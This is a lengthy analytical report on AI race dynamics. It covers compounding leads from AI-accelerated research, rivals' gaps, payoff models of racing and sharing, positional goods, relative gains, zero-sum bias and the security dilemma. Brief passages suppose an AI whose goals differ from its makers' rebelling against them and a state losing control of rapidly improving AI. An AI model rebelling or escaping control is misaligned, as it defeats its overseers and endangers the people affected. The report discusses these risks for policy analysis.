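A lead in AI could also reinforce itself if AI does some of the work of improving AI. Suppose that two developers are six months apart, and that the leader's system is one and a half times as capable as the follower's. In the first case, both improve by 50 percent every six months. In the second, the rate of improvement rises with capability. A developer at level 1 improves by 50 percent in six months, one at level 2 by 100 percent, and one at level 4 by 200 percent.

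| Months | Equal growth: leader, follower | Ratio | Rising growth: leader, follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5, 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5, 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.3, 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.6, 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 3.4, 2.3 | 1.5 | 6.1, 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 18 | 5.1, 3.4 | 1.5 | 24, 6.1 | 4.0 |
| 24 | 7.6, 5.1 | 1.5 | 324, 24 | 13 |

In both cases the follower reaches every level six months after the leader. Rising growth doesn't lengthen that lead, but it makes each month of it worth more. But the leader may have little time to use its advantage. If a chip shortage stopped all growth at level 30, the leader would reach that level before month 24 and the follower would catch up before month 30.

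A lead, measured in time, grows only if the follower improves more slowly than the leader did at the same level. This could happen if the leader used revenue from its customers to buy more chips. If the leader improved by 50 percent every six months and the follower by 40 percent, a six-month lead would become a ten-month lead after two years. Copying shortens the lead, because a follower that learns the leader's methods or steals its model can skip some of the work.

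Some evidence suggests that AI research has begun to speed itself up. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, draws on internal data shared by Anthropic, a leading AI company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

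Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers' labor. She treats capability as the product of computing power and better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, AI must speed up the labor by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Because the easiest discoveries come first, she thinks the speed-up needed by now may be about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

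Her reasoning also shows how compounding could fail. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. If that help grows too slowly, and computing power doesn't make up the difference, progress slows again.

Companies with similar AI may be speeding up too, so METR's assessment doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals. Anthropic also seems to think that its rivals could use what it knows. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was trying to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

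### How far behind the rivals are

Several companies remain close to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organization, compares models on an index that combines many tests. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Google, whose Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. By November 11, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

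Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also only months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each model's release date with the date when a proprietary model reached the same score. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in November 2026. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

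These lags show no steady trend, which fits the example above, where the follower stays the same number of months behind however fast progress becomes. A steady lag is weaker evidence against a growing advantage than it appears, because if progress has doubled in speed, three months now cover about as much ground as six months did before.

Another weakness of the comparison is that it covers only released models, and Raschka notes that the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap also depends on the task. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on tests of hacking ability.

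### Who gets the money

Spending on AI is much more concentrated than ability. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by an investor in Anthropic, puts businesses' spending on AI at $177 billion a year, more than four times the figure a year earlier. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, a Chinese newspaper article about the report, gives the shares. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 69 percent of the total, up from 50 percent a year earlier. The shares are more lopsided in one part of the market, where businesses pay to connect their own software to a language model:

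| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |

Open-weight models fit Rosen's account well. Their share of the text that American businesses process with AI rose from 11 to 19 percent in a year, while their share of spending on models fell from 6 to 4 percent. The average price of using them fell by about two-thirds, to $0.13 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), compared with about $0.70 for closed models. Businesses were paying more than five times as much for closed models, which were often only a few months ahead. Some businesses may have been paying for support, or to avoid Chinese products, since Chinese models received 89 percent of the spending on open ones.

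Falling prices could still shrink the leaders' reward. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think the best open models can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. They describe investors' fear that models will become a commodity, which would ruin the leading companies' profit margins. In the example of the two programs, this would happen if B's version came to be worth $10.90. A would still win every sale, but it could charge only about 10 cents.

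The leaders can also change places. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reported in August that business spending data suggested OpenAI was regaining ground from Anthropic in the United States. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, thinks most of the money goes to the strongest models but no company's lead is permanent. In 2026, the leader has a large advantage over second place, but the market is not winner-take-all, and a leader that falls behind loses that advantage.

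### A lead that could be made permanent

A state with a temporary military lead could use it to stop its rivals from ever catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources for "complete world domination". He thought a single project was most likely to gain this advantage if AI went from roughly human ability to far greater ability within days or weeks, before any rival could follow. If this took years, several projects could advance together.

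Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that coming first would bring this much power. They point out that AI may improve in many small steps, none of them decisive, so a state might need to be fifteen steps ahead of its rival. The best reply is that progress may become so fast that a lead of a few months amounts to many steps, as in the last row of the compounding table. They answer, much as Katzke and Futerman do, that a state might lose control of AI that improved so fast, and would then have no advantage. This makes winning less attractive but doesn't help the loser, who would face the same uncontrolled AI.

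A second doubt concerns what AI can do without factories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a lead in AI would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that someone must still find the minerals, build the drones, supply the energy and train the units that use them. He asks which ability the lead is in, whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether it will outlast the next model release.

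But some dangerous uses of AI need few new weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves warn that AI could help a state find its rival's missiles and nuclear submarines, which would make a disarming first strike more feasible. Hacking doesn't require factories either. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, an open-weight model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download that model, so the test also shows how quickly such abilities spread beyond the leader.

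Rivals could also steal the leader's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level can stop a determined attack by a powerful state, and report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. They accept that AI may help companies improve their defenses. A thief would still need computing power to run the stolen model and improve it. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A stolen model might therefore close the gap only for a while.

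Finally, a rival could attack the leading project, as Katzke and Futerman also warn. An attack might prevent a permanent lead, but only if the rival noticed in time and was willing to risk a war. The prospect of such a lead could therefore be dangerous even if nobody achieved one. Bauschard cites a warning that China might move against Taiwan or attack American interests if it believed that American companies were close to human-level AI.

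Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs to argue that, given these doubts, racing is not the dominant strategy. In the view they oppose, the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which a side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain decisive power, and the payoff when both race to 1 because a race is dangerous.

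Strictly speaking, they are right, but the change is smaller than it sounds. With T and R both at 3, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. If T fell to 2, a state would need to be only 50 percent confident of its rival's restraint to hold back too. The payoffs also leave out the risk, raised above in the case of China, that one side's racing provokes the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state can hold back and use agreements or threats to make its rival less likely to race.

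## Scarcity, abundance and the incentive to fight over shares

Whether a side has reason to fight for a large winner's advantage depends partly on how much it wants the rest of the prize once it is sure of a share. If a new technology could make everyone rich, rivals might lose much of their reason to fight over shares. But this is true only under certain conditions, and some of the things rivals want most stay scarce however rich they become.

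### A fixed stock

Suppose two powers, A and B, each hold half of a fixed amount of land. Dividing it is a zero-sum game, because if A's share rises to 60%, B's must fall to 40%.

Diminishing returns affect the size of these gains and losses. Economists often assume that utility, or how well off someone is by their own standards, rises with the logarithm of resources. Every doubling is then worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million (Drexler, 2024, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*). A gains 0.18 in utility by moving from 0.5 to 0.6, while B loses 0.22 by moving to 0.4. B loses more than A gains, but the two still want opposite things.

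Even when two cautious powers are dividing a fixed stock, both would rather keep half for certain than toss a coin to decide who gets 90 percent, because losing 40 percent of the stock would hurt each of them more than gaining 40 percent would help. War is also a gamble, so both have some reason to settle. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse in the same way. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. If its goals differed from its makers', people might be able to pay it not to rebel, since it would prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a poor chance of a successful rebellion.

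### Drexler's argument for sharing

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that advanced AI could make this reason much stronger. He calls a future "Paretotopian" if almost everyone would be better off than now and almost nobody worse off. In a 2018 talk, he argued that a large enough increase in resources would make such futures achievable, even though dividing the resources would still be zero-sum.

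His argument compares a stock that grows by 50 percent with one that grows a thousandfold. If each side starts with 0.5, the possible divisions include these, with the greedier side's share first:

| | Stock grows to 1.5 | Stock grows to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.75, 0.75 | 500, 500 |
| One side takes all the growth | 1, 0.5 | 999.5, 0.5 |
| One side takes 90% of the total | 1.35, 0.15 | 900, 100 |

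Growth of 50 percent lets both sides gain, but a side that takes 90 percent of the total leaves its rival with less than a third of what it had before. Each side therefore has a lot to win by grabbing and a lot to fear from a grab. After thousandfold growth, the victim of the same grab ends up 200 times richer than it began. (The change comes at fivefold growth, when 10 percent of the new total equals half of the old one.)

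In Drexler's example, the greedy side would get almost ten doublings of its original 0.5 from an equal division of 1,000, and almost eleven from taking 90 percent. From where the two sides stand today, the extra doubling looks small compared with the ten that either could have by sharing.

Finally, an attempt to take nearly everything would provoke resistance, and the resulting conflict could destroy both sides or leave the aggressor without its ten doublings. Drexler argues that this risk makes the attempt worth less than nothing, and that each side does best to aim for a division the others will see as reasonably fair.

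The argument depends on both sides expecting the growth. Drexler notes that the world economy has usually grown by around 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, it takes about 12 years to grow by half and 200 years to grow a thousandfold, so governments have rarely had reason to plan for more than 50 percent growth. He thinks AI could bring thousandfold growth within the period they plan for. In his talk, Drexler urged researchers to draft agreements before governments take this prospect seriously, so that the plans are ready when events discredit the old assumptions. He suggested that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would then look absurd.

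The argument also depends on the two sides making one decision about the whole expansion. Drexler says that a series of small decisions would be different. Thousandfold growth is about seventeen successive expansions of 50 percent. A government that looked only one expansion ahead would face the left-hand column of the table each time and might grab at the first opportunity.

### Testing the argument

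The following example is this report's own. Two powers each hold half of the stock and can either keep their halves or fight. The winner of a fight takes the whole stock. The loser is left with 0.05 from outside it, as foreign aid might provide. With logarithmic utility, fighting is better than sharing if

p ln(1) + (1 − p) ln(0.05) > ln(0.5),

where p is the chance of winning. This simplifies to p > ln(10)/ln(20), or about 77 percent.

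The table shows how this threshold changes with the size of the stock, the loser's fate and the way each power values resources. A power with linear utility values every unit equally. A power with satiable wants gets utility of x/(x + 1) from x units, which rises towards a ceiling of 1.

| Utility | Stock of 1, loser has 0.05 | Stock of 1,000, loser has 0.05 | Stock of 1,000, loser has 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
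| Linear | 47% | 50% | 47% |
| Logarithmic | 77% | 93% | 77% |
| Satiable | 63% | 99.9% | 95% |

(If the loser's share came out of the winner's prize instead, no figure would change by more than three percentage points.)

With logarithmic utility, growth raises the threshold to 93 percent if the loser still has only 0.05. If the loser's share also grows a thousandfold, to 50, the threshold stays at 77 percent, because it depends only on the ratios between outcomes. The winner still has twice what it would have had by sharing, and the loser still has a tenth.

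The comparison between one doubling and ten therefore has a gap. A power that will get most of its ten doublings even if it loses a fight doesn't risk those doublings by starting one. It should compare what it could win with what it could lose, and both have grown by the same amount on a logarithmic scale.

Drexler partly anticipates this in a footnote. He observes that most people would care much more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling a windfall of $100 million, although a logarithmic scale treats the two as equal. If he is right that people's wants are more easily satisfied than the logarithm implies, the bottom row supports him, because the threshold there rises from 63 to 95 percent even when the loser gets 50.

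Growth hardly matters for a power with linear utility. It would fight at even odds in the small world, and in the large world it would never require more than a 50 percent chance of winning.

All these figures apply only if the growth happens whether or not the powers fight. If a war would prevent it, the winner would have a stock of 1 instead of the 500 it could have had by sharing, so no odds would justify a war, even for a power with linear utility. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest when growth depends on peace, for example because the two economies need each other's chips and minerals. It is weaker in the race that Aschenbrenner describes, where the winner's superintelligence would produce the growth.

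If the growth would survive a fight, abundance makes sharing more attractive only if wants can be satisfied or losers are shut out of the growth. Shutting losers out deters a power that can choose peace from fighting, but it also makes coming second much worse for a power that expects a race anyway. In the stag hunts described earlier, a lower payoff for the loser meant each side needed more confidence in its rival before it would hold back. Promising losers a share of the growth reduces the fear of coming second, and does little to encourage aggression if wants can be satisfied.

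### Rivals who want different things

By some values, an outcome gets better in proportion to the resources available. A movement might want to create as many happy lives as possible, or a ruler might want the largest possible empire. Neither would ever have enough, so a thousandfold increase in resources would only give them more to fight over.

An unequal division can help prevent a fight if only one of the two powers has satiable wants. Suppose A has linear utility, B has satiable wants, and the loser of a fight would be left with 0.05. If they split 1,000 equally, A would fight at even odds, while B would need a 99.9 percent chance of winning. If A instead gets 990 and B gets 10, A would need a 99 percent chance of winning and B would need 91 percent. Neither side then has much reason to fight, and B still has 91 percent of everything it could want. This arrangement is impossible in the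 small world, because B would have to give up things it needs.

B might still refuse, because A could probably use its 99 percent of the resources to overpower B later, and B would have to trust A not to. A later section discusses the commitment problem, which is whether a powerful side can make a believable promise not to use its power this way.

### What growth cannot supply

In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, the economist Fred Hirsch argued that no amount of economic growth can satisfy people's desires for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. He called the things that meet these desires positional goods, but never defined the term clearly, and later writers have used it in several ways. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) interprets Hirsch's term as meaning scarce goods whose supply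 can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

The supply can be fixed for physical reasons, as with paintings by the old masters, or for social reasons. A status symbol loses its value when everyone has one, and a little-known tourist destination loses its value when enough people find it. Hirsch also thought that people enjoy leadership less when they have to share it.

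Many of these goods go to the highest bidder, so getting them depends on having more money than the other bidders. Suppose two people want the only house on a hill, and one has $600,000 and the other $400,000. The richer one can get it for just over $400,000. If both become a thousand times richer, the same person can get the same house for just over $400 million. Someone who wanted money only to buy that house would care about shares of wealth and be indifferent to growth.

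Competition for positional goods also wastes effort. Tyssedal explains that when more people want the same leadership jobs, employers demand longer education, and applicants spend more years and money pursuing the same number of posts. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma between the two firms, where both paid to race and neither improved its chances. Tyssedal points out that Hirsch's description of such competition as zero-sum is only roughly right, because the supply of some positional goods can grow a little. A suburb can usually take a few more houses without losing its character, and over decades a country can build roads or restore wild land.

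Richer societies do not necessarily become more obsessed with status. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, accepts that the benefits of ordinary consumption may fall faster than those of status as people get richer. But if more people compete for status, its price also rises, which may discourage them enough to cancel the effect.

Drexler concedes that a desire for relative status limits his argument, but he thinks abundance would ease the problem because large gaps in wealth could exist alongside high living standards for everyone. In his talk, he imagined a world in which billionaires build starships and the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. He also expects information goods to matter more. Any number of people can use the same computer program or drug design, so nobody has to fight for a share of it. He is more worried about people who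 value having power over other people, which growth can't give to everyone.

First place in a technology race is a positional good, since only one competitor can hold it. A promise of cheap access to the winner's technology will not satisfy a government that wants to come first for prestige, but it might satisfy one that wants the medicines and economic growth the technology could bring.

Control over rules is a harder case. If a single authority will decide who may build powerful AI, or who owns the solar system's resources, growth won't create a second one. Rivals can divide some of this control by giving each side a veto or letting each set the rules in its own territory. But a side that controls the rules alone can later change how everything else is divided. A power whose wants can be fully satisfied might therefore fight for control even if it would be content with a tenth of the wealth.

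### When a rival's gains block cooperation

Security can be scarce in a similar way, because a weapon that makes one state safer may make its neighbour less safe. Scholars of international relations argued for years about the consequences. Realists, who emphasize that states must protect themselves because no authority stands above them, held that states care mainly about how their gains compare with a rival's (relative gains). Liberal institutionalists, who think international institutions help states cooperate, put more weight on each state's own gains (absolute gains).

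The political scientist Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), defended the realist view. He argued that a state will refuse a deal that would bring it large gains if it expects its partners to gain more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, discusses the formula that Grieco used to represent this concern:

U = V − k(W − V).

Here V is a state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap between them. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own payoff. As k grows, the game gets closer to zero-sum.

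In Lieshout's example, a deal brings one state 25 and its partner 60. With k at 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, to the first state, so it accepts. This contradicts Grieco's general claim that a state refuses when its partner gains more. If k rose to 0.8, the deal would be worth −3 and the state would refuse. Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance that saves it, even if its ally gains far more.

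The formula also shows how a concern for relative gains can change the game. In the first section's stag hunt, each firm got 5 if both held back, while a firm that raced alone got 4 and its rival got nothing. If the firms also care about the gap, racing alone is worth 4 + 4k. This exceeds 5 once k is above 0.25, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. When the shared hazard is worse, a side must care more about being ahead before it will race against a restrained rival. If an accident would cost each firm 4 instead of 2, for example, racing alone would bring the racer only 2 and its rival −2, and k would have to exceed 0.75.

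This agrees with *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991), which found that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the absolute payoffs don't already form a prisoner's dilemma. *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995), which defends the institutionalist side, concludes from Snidal's work that relative gains are unlikely to have much effect when cooperation offers large absolute gains.

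According to Snidal, the effect weakens further when more than two states are rivals, because two states that make a deal both gain on everyone left out of it. Suppose a state cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of its rivals. With one rival, it would refuse the deal that gives it 25 and its partner 60, because it would fall behind by 35. If three more states are left out of the deal and gain nothing, the average gain of its four rivals is only 15, so the state comes out 10 ahead and accepts. Refusing could also be dangerous, since its partner might make the deal with another state.

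According to a research fellowship summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, Snidal drew too general a conclusion from a model in which only two states cooperate, and his result fails for public goods, which benefit everyone, when many states are involved. Restraint in a dangerous technology is partly a public good, because it also makes countries outside an agreement safer. Those countries may even catch up while the members hold back. Relative gains could still matter in AI even though the world has many countries. If Washington and Beijing each regard the other as their only serious competitor, the race is close to the two-state case, where the realist argument is strongest.

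### Why a state would care

The formula leaves k unexplained. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that concern for relative gains arises from the constraints states face, and that scholars had been wrong to treat it as a difference in what states want. In his model, a state that wants only to be well off will still worry about its rival's gains if the rival could turn them into military strength and use that strength with little loss to itself.

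For example, suppose A and B each have 100, and a deal would bring A 25 and B 60, leaving them with 125 and 160. B's larger economy would then give it a 62 percent chance of winning a war in which the winner takes the combined 285. B could expect about 177 from a war and A about 108, before subtracting the cost of fighting. Without the deal, the two would be equal and neither would gain by attacking.

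If war reduces each side's payoff by 10, B will attack after the deal, because it can expect 167 instead of 160. That would leave A with an expected 98, less than the 100 it has now, so A refuses the deal. If war reduces each side's payoff by 20, B can expect only 157 from attacking, so it won't. A then accepts the deal and keeps its 125. A wants as much as possible for itself in both cases, but only when war does less damage does it behave as if it cared about relative gains.

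A political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), draws on Powell's work to argue that the old debate confused an effect with a cause. It also makes the more radical claim that all gains are relative, because any good worth fighting over can be divided, and a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other. It cites the 1993 agreement between China and India to respect the existing line along their disputed border, in which India accepted less territory than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed.

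When two countries dispute a border, the total land is fixed, so one gains only what the other loses. This describes a growing economy less well. If the total stock of resources grows from 1 to 1,000 units, a country that keeps half of it goes from 0.5 to 500 units and can feed and heal many more people, though its share is unchanged. Whether the share matters more than the amount depends on whether the country's rival could use its own 500 units to attack.

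Powell's point is also a problem for Drexler. If every resource in the example were multiplied by a thousand, B's expected gain from attacking, before costs, would rise from about 17 to about 17,000. If the cost of war stayed at 20, this growth would make a safe deal unsafe. Abundance makes peace more secure only if war also becomes more costly, defence becomes easier, or the stronger side has all it wants.

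Keohane and Martin likewise conclude that how much relative gains matter depends on whether military technology favours attack or defence, and on the number of major states. They note that even John Mearsheimer, the realist they are answering, admits that states may worry less about relative gains when defence has the advantage. This can happen when each side has nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. Drexler believes that new technology could make defence secure even between states with very unequal resources, but his article does not make the full case for this. If AI instead helped a state find its rival's missiles and submarines, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear, relative gains would matter more, even in a much richer world.

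## How a race comes to be seen as zero-sum

In Powell's model, a state has a sound reason to worry about a rival's gains, but people also tend to assume that the total to be gained is fixed when it isn't. Researchers have found this habit in villages, classrooms and everyday trade. States also tend to read a rival's precautions as preparations for attack. Together, these habits can lead a government to believe that only one side can gain from a race and that the other side has already started racing, even when neither is true.

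### The belief in a fixed total

In the best-known description of this belief, *Peasant Society and the Image of Limited Good* (1965), the anthropologist George Foster argued that the villagers of Tzintzuntzan in Mexico behaved as if everything worth having, including land, health, friendship and honour, existed in a fixed amount that nobody could increase. One family could then get ahead only at the expense of others, so any sign of success looked like a threat to the whole village. Foster once took a friend from the village, who was working in California, to stay at his home in Berkeley. The friend waited until they were safely away from the labour camp to mention that his brother was there too, because he had not wanted to spoil the treat by sharing it.

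Foster inferred this belief from what villagers did, not from anything they told him. He thought it was usually close to the truth in economic matters, because land was scarce, farming methods had hardly changed for centuries, and extra work did not make the village noticeably richer. The belief became mistaken when the national economy began to offer villagers ways to get ahead without making their neighbours worse off. Foster therefore advised governments to create such opportunities and expect the belief to fade.

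In *Zero-sum bias*, Meegan (2010) tested whether people see competition even where the rules exclude it. The University of Guelph in Canada forbids its teachers to ration high grades, so if every student does excellent work, every student should get an A. Meegan told students there that 19 of the 20 students in a class had given presentations, showed them the 19 grades, and asked them to predict the last student's grade. If the 19 grades were high, a sensible guess is that the marking was generous and the last student would do well too. The percentages below are derived from Meegan's test statistics.

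| Grades of the first 19 students | Predicted an A or B | Predicted a D or F |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: mostly high | 50% | 24% |
| Experiment 1: evenly spread | 72% | 4% |
| Experiment 2: mostly low | 55% | 15% |
| Experiment 2: evenly spread | 70% | 4% |

Students who saw mostly high grades were about six times as likely to predict a D or F as those who saw an even spread, as if the good grades had run out. A belief that luck evens out would not explain the results, because it would also have made students more hopeful after a run of low grades, but they became less hopeful. In a third experiment, with 368 students, those whom Meegan had reminded of the grading policy were less likely to predict a low grade.

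The same example can illustrate the opposite mistake of overlooking real competition. Schubert points out in *Positive sum-bias* that a generous grade seems to help one student and hurt nobody, but slightly reduces every other student's chance of a good job, because good jobs are limited even if grades are not. Similarly, rivals in a technology race can share the benefits, but they can't all come first.

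Voluntary trade is a cleaner test, because people don't normally agree to an exchange they expect to leave them worse off. Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, described 12 ordinary exchanges to 86 people and asked whether each party ended up better or worse off. The ratings of 88 percent of participants implied that at least one exchange produced no overall gain. But the average participant judged fewer than four exchanges this way, and more than half of those were barters.

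Participants thought that buyers had lost about five times as often as sellers, as if money were worth more than the things it buys. *Win–Win Denial* (2021), a fuller account of the research, reports that when a woman paid $30 for a shirt, 54 percent thought both sides had gained and 38 percent thought the shop had gained at her expense. Giving a reason for each exchange cut the 88 percent to about 40 percent. Even an empty reason lowered it, such as that the woman bought the shirt because she wanted it. Many participants had apparently not asked themselves why the buyer agreed.

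### Who holds it

Some people are more inclined than others to see situations as zero-sum. For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2026), Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. They asked how much people agreed with four statements. Three were that an ethnic group, an income class or non-citizens generally get richer at the expense of others, and the fourth was that when one country makes more money from trade, the other makes less. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (the correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.57), so the economists combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most zero-sum.

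Family history predicted zero-sum scores. On a five-step scale of household income relative to other families, respondents scored about 0.02 lower for each step they had risen above their parents. Rises in earlier generations were associated with similar differences. Immigrants, their children and their grandchildren also had lower scores, while people with enslaved ancestors had higher ones. In international survey data, people held less zero-sum views if they grew up during faster economic growth, scoring about 0.02 lower for five percentage points of extra annual growth during their first 20 years.

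These differences are small and do not prove that experience caused the beliefs. But they fit Foster's account, in which people learn from the economy they grew up in and may apply the lesson to one that works differently. Such beliefs also seem to be measurable outside the United States. *A test of construct isomorphism of the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game* compared answers to another questionnaire in 43 countries and found that the scores meant the same thing for individuals as for whole nations.

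The four American statements did not mention technology, so the survey cannot show who believes in an AI race. But the American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026) suggests that Donald Trump's rhetoric, which pitted China against the United States, among other pairs, may have appealed to voters with a zero-sum outlook.

Seeing a situation as zero-sum can lead people to avoid it rather than act aggressively. *The fear of conflict leads people to systematically avoid potentially valuable zero-sum* reports experiments in which people avoided situations they thought were zero-sum, even when this lowered their expected reward. A government cannot avoid a powerful rival as easily as a job applicant can avoid a competitive post, but it may avoid negotiating if it thinks any agreement must have a loser.

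### The spiral

Even governments that know they could both gain from restraint can frighten each other into a race. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained how in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He defined the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But a navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

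From there, two states that want only to keep what they have can reach an arms race in five steps:

1. State A builds weapons as a precaution.
2. State B cannot see A's motives, but it can see weapons that A could use against it.
3. B builds weapons of its own.
4. A knows that its own intentions are peaceful and assumes that B knows this too. It concludes that B had no reason to be afraid and must be planning an attack.
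5. A builds more weapons, and B draws the same conclusion about A.

The fourth step is the crucial one, and Jervis found an example in a 1949 US Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and likened any objecting country to guilty people who flee when nobody is chasing them. By this reasoning, a Soviet objection would prove that the Soviet Union was aggressive.

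This assumption can greatly change what A infers when B arms. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is aggressive, and that an aggressive B would arm with 90 percent probability. If A understands that a peaceful B would probably be frightened and arm with 80 percent probability, seeing B arm raises A's estimate that B is aggressive only to 33 percent. If A instead thinks a peaceful B would have nothing to fear and would arm with just 10 percent probability, seeing B arm raises the estimate to 79 percent, and a second round of arming raises it to 97 percent. In a stag hunt, losing this much confidence in B can be enough to make A race instead of holding back, even though B may have been peaceful throughout.

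Like the participants who did not ask why the woman bought the shirt, A has not considered how the situation looks to the other side. Officials can also forget that mutual restraint is possible. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Building alone would give Britain a "defensive advantage" and Russia an "offensive advantage". If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money. The memorandum favoured building.

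As Jervis notes, the author never considered what would happen if neither country built. In the terms used earlier, the author compared T, S and P but not R. Without R, nobody could tell whether Britain and Russia were in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock, or whether an agreement was worth seeking.

A state caught in a spiral could try to prove its good intentions by building only defensive weapons. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) explains why this often fails. When defence has the advantage, every state prefers defensive weapons, so choosing them reveals little, and only large and risky concessions will then convince a rival. A state can reveal its motives safely only if offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither kind has the advantage. AI seems to fail the first condition, because a model that finds weaknesses in a country's own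 software can also find them in its rival's.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

In the 20th century, the United States twice raced against a rival that was much further behind than Americans thought. Both mistakes were about the rival's progress rather than whether both sides could gain. Such mistakes matter as much, because a government that thinks its rival is ahead and determined to win will see little point in restraint.

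The first rival was Nazi Germany. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, feared that Germany was ahead of them.

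The German army concluded in 1942 that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. German physicists continued a small effort to build a reactor, but they never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which a team in Chicago did in December 1942. Late in 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos read a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was not close to having a bomb.

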